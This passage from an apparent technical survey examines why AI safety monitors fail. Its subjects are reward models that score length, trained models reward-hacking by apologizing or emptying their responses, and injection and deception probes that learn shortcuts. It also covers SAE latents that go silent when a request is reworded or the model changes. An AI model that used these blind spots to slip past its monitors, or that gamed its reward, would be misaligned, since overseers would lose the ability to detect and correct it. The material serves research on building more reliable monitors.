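A comparison records which response won but not why. If longer responses win more often in the training data, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring length, much as a probe can learn a shortcut. Such surface cues do predict the winner in the training data, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) stresses, and they fail only when the data change.

The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this. Its hard part compares plain correct responses with more elaborate wrong ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a standard reward model's scores on this part had a correlation of 0.49 with response length. The paper's alternative, which builds the score from a sparse set of non-negative factors, lowered the correlation to 0.12.

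This bias toward length can make a monitor flag safe responses and miss harmful ones. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a safe response and 1 point for every 200 words. A safe refusal of 50 words scores 2.25 and a harmful answer of 600 words scores 3, so an alarm triggered by low scores would flag the refusal before the harmful answer.

A reward model can have low training loss even when its scores have stopped discriminating between responses. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models memorize the training pairs that break a rule such as "longer is better", but still fall back on the rule for responses unlike the training data. They also memorized details of how the datasets were made, including which language model had written a response. Ideally, they would have learned general rules and memorized only the truly difficult pairs.

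One remedy is to reweight the training data. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the loss on different parts of RM-Bench. It uses these estimates to calculate weights that should reduce the bias, then retrains the reward model with them. The method needs benchmark examples that separate style from quality, so it can only target biases that someone has already thought to test.

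Another approach uses an SAE to check the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that reward models can give contradictory preferences when someone rewrites a response without changing its meaning. The paper identifies a pattern in the SAE's latents that distinguishes these unstable cases, and uses it to correct the reward model without retraining. This kind of check is itself a learned monitor, so dead or absorbed latents can cause faults in it too.

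### Responses that look alike inside the model

A scalar reward model turns each response into a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, a list of numbers, and computes the score from it. Two responses with the same hidden state therefore get the same score, however different they are in quality.

Nearly identical hidden states also make learning slow. Take a simple reward model with the score $r = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, and suppose that only the weights $\mathbf{u}$ can change. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ widens the gap for a pair by

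$$\eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}})\big)\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{win}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{lose}}\rVert^2.$$

Halving the distance between the hidden states makes the gap between their scores grow a quarter as fast. Two sets of instructions that differ only in one dangerous dose could easily have hidden states that are close together, since nearly all their words are the same.

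*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the same simplification to argue that the structure of the hidden states largely determines how such a model scores new responses. Its experiments, which trained all the weights, agreed with the analysis. Dependence on hidden states is also a strength, because the alternative tested in the paper, which computes rewards from a language model's own word probabilities, relied more on exact wording and generalized worse.

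Hidden states can also be too spread out. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that pairwise training makes their lengths vary excessively. Since the score is proportional to the length of the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, a reward model can widen the gap between two responses' scores by lengthening a hidden state that already scores highly, without learning any new distinction. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that the model discriminates well.

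### Step-level scores with a trivial solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. It could show a reviewer where the reasoning first goes wrong, but expert labels for every step are expensive. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train one without these labels.

The method uses a general language model to estimate how plausible it is that the first error comes at step $j$. It puts a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after step $j$, then adds up the log probabilities that the language model gives to these marks. For the hypothesis that there is no error, every step gets a "+". The method scores about 13 solutions together, and the model sees the earlier solutions and their marks when it scores later ones, because language models tend to judge better when they see several cases at once. The process reward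 model then learns to choose error positions with a high joint score.

This joint scoring opened up two trivial solutions. The score could become very high if every solution had its first error at step 1, or if none had an error at all. After a run of identical labels, the language model expects the same label again, whatever the next solution contains. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when too many labels fall at these two extremes. For a solution with $T_n$ steps, they define the weight

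$$W_n = 1 + \log\sqrt{T_n + 1}.$$

The penalty applies to any amount by which the total weight of solutions labelled at an extreme exceeds 75% of the batch's total weight. In a batch of ten equally long solutions, seven extreme labels incur no penalty. If each solution has six steps, eight extreme labels lower the average score per solution by about 0.10, and ten lower it by 0.49.

This is a mild safeguard, and changing the cutoff did not significantly change the results. But it assumes that correct solutions don't make up nearly all of the data. If 95% of the solutions in real traffic were correct, "no error" would be the right label for nearly all of them, and the penalty would favour inventing mistakes.

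A second term keeps the reward model from becoming certain too early. When this term was too weak, the model's answers became nearly fixed within 400 training steps, yet its joint scores were the highest of any run. Selecting the run with the best training score would therefore have selected the collapsed model.

The benchmark ProcessBench scores a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that trivially reports no errors gets 0. The trained model scored between 40 and 58 on the benchmark's four parts, compared with 27 to 50 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The trained model still found the first error in only 34–44% of the flawed solutions.

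### When the trained model exploits the score

All these faults can exist before anyone uses the reward model to train a language model. Reward hacking begins when the language model learns to exploit one of them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. This scoring fault led to reward hacking when the language model kept apologizing and receiving high scores, and its training collapsed.

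Language models exploit different reward models in different ways. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against two process reward models, one trained on human step labels and the other unsupervised. With the first, the language model produced empty or meaningless responses after about 30 iterations. With the second, its responses shrank to a single sensible step after about 100 iterations.

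In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and optimized against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

A reward model used only to check finished outputs does not push the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly. But if developers reuse their training reward model as a monitor, training has already pushed the outputs in that direction. A separate reward model trained on other data is less likely to score the same things too highly.

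## Probes that learn the wrong cue

Like the reward models that learned to score length, a probe learns whatever separates its training labels. Each training example shifts the weights in proportion to

$$(y - \sigma(s))\,\mathbf{x},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and $\sigma(s)$ is the probe's current probability. If the weights start at zero and the two groups are equally large, the first step moves them along the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation. That difference includes everything that sets the two groups apart, whether or not it has anything to do with the meaning of the label.

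Suppose a probe is meant to detect attacks from activations with two coordinates. The first averages 1 on attacks and 0 on harmless text. The second tracks length, and because the training attacks are long, it averages 3 on attacks and 0 on harmless text. Both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe is then $s = x_1 + 3x_2 - 5$. It catches 94% of attacks and flags 6% of harmless texts, with an AUROC of 0.99. But it also flags 90% of harmless texts that are as long as the attacks, and its AUROC for separating attacks from those texts is only 0.59. A probe using $x_1$ alone would reach 0.76 on the same comparison, so relying on length also obscures the real signal.

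As with the code-detecting probe described earlier, held-out data from the same source can't reveal this fault, because the test attacks are long too and the AUROC stays at 0.99. The fault shows up only on examples where the cue doesn't match the label, such as short attacks or long harmless inputs.

### Control tasks

The first systematic check on probes dealt with a different worry, that a probe might memorize its task instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the early language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They defined

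$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence that it found anything more in the activations. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

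Later papers questioned how to interpret the control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving every word a fixed tag removes all ambiguity and can make the control trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a language model with random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

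A more serious limitation for a safety monitor is that random labels are as unrelated to the shortcut as they are to the target property. A probe that detects code instead of malware requests does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it looks selective. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. High selectivity is evidence against memorization, but it can't show which of two properties the probe reads when both fit the labels.

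### Gibberish that scores like an attack

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found that a probe had learned the wrong cue in a model that operates websites from screenshots. They pasted banners with malicious instructions onto some screenshots and trained a linear probe to tell these from clean ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.998. When they retrained the probe on shuffled labels, it scored 0.492 on the real labels, so memorization could not explain the result.

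They then replaced the text in the banner and kept its position, size, font and colour. The original probe separated banners of scrambled characters from clean screenshots just as well, at 0.998. It scored 0.489, which is chance, when distinguishing malicious banners from scrambled ones. It scored 0.72 when distinguishing them from harmless interface instructions, and 0.99 from coloured rectangles without text. The probe seems to respond mostly to the presence of a certain kind of text. Given the 0.72 score, it may also be somewhat sensitive to meaning, but the test had only 20 attacked screenshots and five harmless instructions.

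Li and colleagues also tried injections in the page's underlying text. There, four numbers about each step gave an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.71 and 0.77 for the probes. This gap overstates the probes' weakness because one of the four numbers was the amount of text added relative to the clean version of the same step. That number is zero for every clean step by construction, and a deployed monitor has no clean version to compare with.

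### Injected instructions in an agent's reading

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) is the most thorough study of a probe shortcut and the drawbacks of removing one. An agent that reads emails, files and web pages can come across instructions that an attacker has planted there, which is called indirect prompt injection. A probe can screen everything the agent reads and send suspicious items to a slower second check.

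Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, which simulates banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Nemotron, gpt-oss and Gemma families. The probe reads the model's activations just before the agent acts. The label is positive if the agent has just read injected text.

The usual training data contain only attacked runs, and the negatives are the other moments in those runs. Injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so positives differ from negatives in timing and length as well. To separate these differences, Kale and Vishwanath built five test cases for the same moment of the same task:

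| Test case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | An attacker's request inside a formatted block addressed to the agent | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The same document with no injection | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The same formatted block around a harmless notice | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop | No |

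In one task, the agent opens a bill it has to pay. In the real attack, the bill also contains a request to send money to the attacker. In the look-alike, a block with the same greeting and signature says a planning review has moved to Friday.

Before testing the probes, they fitted a classifier to seven numbers that don't involve activations. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs (texts returned by the tools the agent calls) and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs so far. All seven are available in live use, unlike the comparison with a clean version in Li and colleagues' baseline.

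On the usual test, this seven-number classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. Against clean twins, which share the position, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. A high score on the usual test is therefore almost no evidence that a probe detects injections.

### What matched negatives repair

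The repair adds matched negatives to the training data. These are harmless examples that share a positive example's incidental traits. For every formatted attack in the training set, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean counterpart and a harmless look-alike. They also added ordinary moments from runs without attacks as negatives, and plain-text attacks as positives. These changes increased the number of negatives by only about a tenth.

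They tested the result in familiar applications, with tasks mostly absent from training, and in new ones, where they trained on two applications and tested on the other two. The figures are medians over the six models, at the default threshold of 0.5:

| Share flagged | Standard probe, familiar | Repaired probe, familiar | Standard probe, new | Repaired probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that fooled the agent | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
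| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

Some of the improvement comes from the repaired probe's stronger regularization. With the same regularization but the old training data, the classifier flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. The new data account for most of the drop in flagged twins and nearly all of the drop in flagged look-alikes.

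Adding the new examples one kind at a time shows which shortcut each removes, and where the price comes from:

| Training data | Clean twins flagged, familiar | Look-alikes flagged, familiar | Plain-text attacks flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 57% | 96% | 87% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 83% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 76% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 60% |
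| With plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 89% |
| With everything | 17% | 11% | 58% |

(The first row differs slightly from the figures above because every row here reads the layer that the repaired probe uses.)

Clean twins mainly remove the position shortcut. The same number of clean examples from other moments helps much less, so the benefit comes mostly from taking negatives from the points where attacks occur. Look-alikes remove the formatting shortcut, but they also cause most of the drop in detection of plain-text attacks in new applications.

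The repaired probe misses some attacks partly because its scores are lower overall in new applications, so fewer attacks reach the threshold. It still ranks plain-text attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe does, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed attacks but would also cause more false alarms. The results also vary a lot between models. With thresholds that flag 5% of clean twins in new applications, the repaired probe caught 82% of real attacks on Gemma-4 and the standard probe caught 30%, but on the two Nemotron models the repaired probe did slightly worse than the standard one.

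A strict threshold can hide the shortcut without any new training data. Kale and Vishwanath also set each threshold to flag 1% of an application's own normal tool outputs. Most clean twins score higher than normal traffic but lower than successful attacks, so a threshold this strict lies above most of them. In new applications, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that fooled the agent, while the repaired probe caught 74%. The repaired probe still caught more in familiar applications, at 94% against 86%. The case for matched negatives is therefore strongest when a monitor has to run at a looser threshold or when its traffic contains a lot of harmless text that looks like an attack.

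The repair also covers only the format used in training, because all the training look-alikes used one attack template. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other templates, the repaired probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the training template. An obvious next step is to make look-alikes for every template, but someone would first have to list the templates.

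### Honest talk about deception

Deception probes have a harder target because people disagree about which examples should count as deceptive. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on two sets of contrasting examples. In one, a language model stated facts after being instructed to be honest or dishonest. The other used role-play in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

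Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. That threshold error is not evidence about which cue the probes learned. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes can respond to deception as a topic, and so fire on honest answers in conversations about deception.

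Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes on examples that look deceptive but that they labelled honest. These included sarcasm, games in which only wrong answers count, and an actor or translator repeating someone else's deceptive line. Both probes often had high false-alarm rates.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues responsible. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. They then placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions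 fell from 0.86 to 0.44, worse than guessing. The AUROC of the probe trained on role-play fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

One likely cue is whether an answer follows instructions. In a further test, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The two probes scored 0.17 and 0.39, which means they usually rated the wrong answer as more honest.

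Von Klinski and colleagues' repair resembles a matched negative. They trained a probe on simple true and false statements and added questions with prompts that required the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer went with telling the truth. This probe scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same prompt, and 1.00 on the bracket test and two others like it. The 0.98 is better evidence than the perfect scores, which are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data around the cues in those tests.

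A probe can pass such tests and still rely on a shortcut that nobody has thought of. An earlier probe reads the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4, it passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

The two groups also label role-play differently. Gupta and colleagues count a falsehood as honest when the model is playing a medieval peasant, because the character doesn't know better. Von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood as a lie when the model is playing a medieval physician, because its usual assistant persona would contradict the claim and the user is misled either way. The same alarm can be a false positive in one test and a correct detection in the other. No training method can determine which definition of a lie to use, so a developer has to choose one before collecting matched examples.

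### One request in a million tokens

A probe can detect a suitable cue on each token and still fail because of how it combines tokens. Kramár and colleagues found this when they tested probes meant to detect cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a historical breach. But the training prompts were short, and some test prompts approached a million tokens.

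Averaging scores over all the tokens in a prompt explains much of the trouble. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, just above an alarm threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to cause an alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing at least one. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

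The design that Kramár and colleagues selected lies between the two. A small network first transforms each token's activation, and an attention head then gives the token a value $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. For every window of ten tokens, the probe computes a weighted average,

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

and keeps the highest one. A short attack can then stand out in a long prompt, but a single odd token has less influence.

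| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 5% | 75% |
| Attention over all tokens | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 1% | 29% | 5% |
| Highest ten-token attention average | 3% | 1% | 26% | 11% |

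The windowed probe nearly matched an attention probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. This is a convincing fix for long prompts. The windowed probe helped much less with attacks spread over several turns. It still missed a quarter of them, although the training data included such conversations. In these attacks, the harmful intent emerges gradually, so a window of ten tokens may contain nothing suspicious. The linear probe with a moving average missed few of these attacks, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, which would make it useless for anyone who works in security.

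### A handful of positives

Matched data are hard to build when there are very few positives to match, as may be the case for rare forms of misbehaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positives. They compared training sets that had equally few negatives with sets that had many (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers).

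For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

Negatives help so much when positives are scarce because they rule out traits that the positives share by chance. If 1,000 independent traits each appear in half of all texts, then with three positives and three negatives, about 16 traits will by chance appear in every positive and no negative. The probe can't separate these from the real cue using those examples. With the same three positives and 1,750 negatives, practically no trait will fit by chance.

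But extra negatives remove only the cues that positives share by chance. If all three positives came from the same test scenario, they share its vocabulary, and the probe can still learn that vocabulary as a cue because ordinary negatives from elsewhere lack it, however many are added. Kale and Vishwanath's clean examples from the wrong moments helped little for the same reason. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw a hint of this on a second spam dataset, of text messages instead of emails, where the extra negatives lowered recall by 3 points with up to ten positives and by 6 points with 50 to 150.

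Adding a moderate number of synthetic positives can also help. Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model raised recall by 10 points, about as much as doubling it with real spam. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, probably because the probes started to learn the generating model's style as another shortcut.

The word "reliable" in the title is therefore too strong for monitoring in general. The probes worked with few positives when negatives were plentiful, the test data resembled the training data, and the language model could already answer correctly. The researchers removed the cases where it could not. Spam is also an easy concept for current models. A new kind of misalignment may not be, and a developer with only three examples of it would need them all for training, leaving none to test the probe.

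### Asking the model to classify

Researchers can also change the activations that the probe reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. They then discarded the instruction, so the model's reply to the user stayed the same. For each of their datasets, they tested a probe trained only on the others.

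The AUROC rose by an average of 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. Asking for the label "A" or "B", without explaining either, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", except at strict thresholds, where the meaningful labels did better. An instruction also improved most of the probes that pool over many tokens, although the best wording differed between designs.

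Adding the instruction is easy enough to be worth trying with any probe. But a better ranking across datasets doesn't show which cue the probe uses, and David and Fomin don't claim that it detects harmfulness itself. Since meaningless labels work nearly as well, the instruction probably makes whatever distinction the probe has learned easier to read. If that distinction is a shortcut, prompting alone is unlikely to remove it.

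### Paying for false alarms with a second check

A developer can also leave the shortcut in place and use a slower classifier to filter out the false alarms. At the default threshold in familiar applications, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the slower classifier, compared with 74,000 for the repaired probe. At one second per output, the classifier would run for 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 with the repaired one. If a quarter of normal tool outputs contained a harmless instruction, the projected numbers would rise to 463,000 and 139,000 outputs.

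Kramár and colleagues ran the second check, a language model, only when the probe's score was neither very high nor very low. Otherwise, they used the probe's classification. With Gemini 2.5 Flash checking about 8% of inputs, this method made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of always using Flash. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

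The middle range also catches some attacks that the probe would have missed on its own, but not those that the probe confidently scores low, such as a short attack averaged over 900,000 tokens. Those attacks need better pooling first, because they never reach a later stage. For false alarms, the choice between matched data and a second check depends mostly on how much work and computing time each requires. Matched data take work once for each known shortcut, while a second check uses computing time on every alarm but can also deal with shortcuts that nobody has identified.

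A second check loses its advantage if it has learned the same shortcut as the probe. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on word counts from the latest tool output, without any activations. When trained on the old data, it flagged 81% of harmless look-alikes in familiar applications, so it would have confirmed most of the probe's false alarms. Training it on the matched data reduced this to 4%.

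## How a faulty unit silences an alarm

A monitor that misses an attack gives the same output as one with nothing to report. With an SAE watchlist, the concept being monitored may have no latent of its own, or the watched latent may cover only some cases of the concept. Under TopK, a latent can match the input well and still be set to zero because it isn't among the $k$ largest. A latent that worked during training can also stop activating after the language model or its inputs change.

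### Half the cases and a healthy dashboard

Suppose a dictionary splits malware requests among three latents that never fire together. The first covers 50% of the cases, the second 30% and the third 20%. Only the first has a label that mentions malware, so only the first is on the watchlist. If $c_i$ is the share of cases that latent $i$ covers and $r_i$ is the chance that it fires on one of them in practice, then

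$$\text{recall} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{watchlist}} c_i\, r_i .$$

Even with $r_1 = 1$, recall is only 50%. If new wording stopped the first latent from firing in 40% of its cases, recall would fall to 30%.

The usual metrics would not reveal this. The other two latents still fire on the requests that the alarm misses, so the reconstruction does not get worse. The watched latent fires at a steady rate and is neither dead nor dense. Every alarm may be correct. The alarm goes off on 500 of 1,000 malware requests, and those 500 alarms look like good evidence that it works.

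Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt falls at random into one of the three parts, half the attackers get through on their first attempt, 75% by their second and 87.5% by their third.

Adding the other two latents to the watchlist would raise recall to 100% but also add their false alarms. But someone would have to find them first, and neither is labeled as related to malware.

### Concepts too rare for a latent

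Dictionaries tend to leave out rare concepts, which matters for monitoring because dangerous requests are rare. Templeton and colleagues checked how well their dictionaries covered families of related concepts, including London's boroughs. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named the concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model describe each one. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Even in a dictionary of 34 million latents, they found one for only about 60% of the boroughs, although the model could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. The true gap may be a little smaller, since a borough would count as missing if its latent ranked below fifth or had a poor description.

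Based on the reported frequency threshold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only if there were around a billion live latents. A combination of latents can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But a watchlist of single latents can't detect the combination, because either latent alone would flag far too much text. A developer would have to know about the concept in advance and write a rule that requires both latents.

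Results on artificial data are worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions makes the task hard, so these percentages may not hold for language models. The bias toward frequent features probably does, since it matches what Templeton and colleagues saw.

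Wider dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted a curve to how SAE error changes with width on one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. If the trend continues, about 19% of the variance would stay unexplained however wide the dictionary.

### Latents that only roughly match their labels

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well latents match simple concepts in 36 SAEs on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. Most were too broad, such as a latent for b that also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for the b-latent scored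 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

In one TopK SAE, the latent for s missed 682 tokens that start with s. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. This is absorption, but the "st" latent also fired on "estanding", so it was not simply a narrower version of the s latent. Elsewhere, many latents each accounted for about 1% of the misses. To restore full recall, a developer might have to add dozens of latents to the watchlist, most of them labelled as ordinary words.

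A label can also mislead because the examples behind it are too similar. Anthropic's April 2025 update described units that seemed specific to bomb-making in examples from a public dataset. More varied prompts showed that one of them also responds to usernames, code and emoji. A username containing "bombayrocks" activated it at 115% of the level of the strongest public example, while "How to make a bomb" reached 89%. An alarm set at that example's level would flag the username and miss the request.

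### Losing a place in the top k

Under TopK, a latent can fall silent although its own evidence has not changed at all. Zhang and colleagues give a small example with $k = 2$ and an input $x$ that is a single number. Three latents have the pre-activations $1$, $x + 2$ and $-x + 2$:

| Input | First latent | Second latent | Third latent | Does the first latent fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = -2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
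| $x = 0$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| $x = 2$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

The same thing happened to the s-latent. On most of the tokens it missed, its pre-activation was positive but other latents outranked it.

An attacker can cause such a loss without trying, just by wording a request differently. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, frequent latents almost always did. For rarer latents the share was much lower, and it fell as $k$ rose:

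| $k$ | Rarer latents that still fire on the paraphrase | Texts with almost no gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 65% | 10% |
| 64 | 59% | 27% |
| 128 | 50% | 54% |

In one case, a latent took the last of the 128 places on the original sentence but fell to 155th on the paraphrase, although the meaning was the same. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so a developer who chose $k$ by reconstruction error would have picked the least reliable setting. The width of the dictionary made little difference.

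More places lead to more losses because the extra places go to latents with weak, nearly equal pre-activations, which a small change reorders. A smaller $k$ is a poor remedy for a monitor because it excludes these latents from the start. For example, a latent that ranks 100th has no place to lose when $k$ is 32. A latent can also stop firing without being outranked. With a large $k$ the cutoff often lies below zero, so a latent can keep its place but stop firing because its own pre-activation turned negative.

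These figures may understate the problem for safety monitoring. "Rare" in this experiment means firing on 0.5–5% of inputs, and the averages leave out anything rarer, which would include most latents for dangerous requests. The researchers also averaged each text's activations into one vector before testing the latents, so the rates could differ for single tokens.

Huang and colleagues' repair trains the SAE on pairs of texts and paraphrases. For each latent $i$ that fires on the original, it adds the penalty

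$$\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\; m - (\pi_i' - B')\big),$$

where $\pi_i'$ is the latent's pre-activation on the paraphrase, $B'$ is a smoothed average of the pre-activations just below the cutoff, and $m$ is the lead that the latent should have over them. On texts that played no part in choosing the settings, the share of rarer latents that survived paraphrasing rose from 47% to 56%, with almost no effect on reconstruction. The gain was under 2 points on a Qwen model, where 93% already survived, and there was no gain on Gemma 2. It is a partial repair at best, since 44% of these latents still go silent.

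A monitor could avoid slot loss by comparing a watched latent's pre-activation with the alarm threshold. This needs no extra computation, because the encoder has already calculated the value. The drawback is that it would also bring back false alarms that the competition between latents removes. Zhang and colleagues show that the competition's net effect on errors is the number of true cases a latent loses to other latents minus the number of false ones. A developer would therefore need to test both versions on labelled examples.

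SAEs without a fixed number of active latents also lose latents when the wording changes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding up to five compatible adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents active on the noun. The results were similar across several SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause. Of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had pre-activations near zero on the noun, which suggests that they had fallen slightly below their thresholds instead of being strongly suppressed. A lower threshold might recover some of them, though Bolik and colleagues did not test this.

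### After the model or the traffic changes

An SAE's weights stay fixed after training, even though the language model often changes. Latent A from the worked example fires when $x_1$ exceeds 1. The four malware tokens have $x_1$ values of 7, 5, 3 and 0.8, so it catches three of them. Suppose a new version of the language model stores part of the same information along other directions, and $x_1$ on malware tokens drops by two thirds, to 2.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.3. Latent A now catches only two of the four, so its recall drops from 75% to 50%. Its firing rate drops only from 4% to 3%, because it still fires on the antivirus question.

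An update that moved the average activation would be easier to spot. It would shift the pre-activation of latent $i$ by $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ on every token, so many latents could go silent or become dense at once. Both cases follow from how an encoder works, but the experiments described so far don't show how often real updates cause them.

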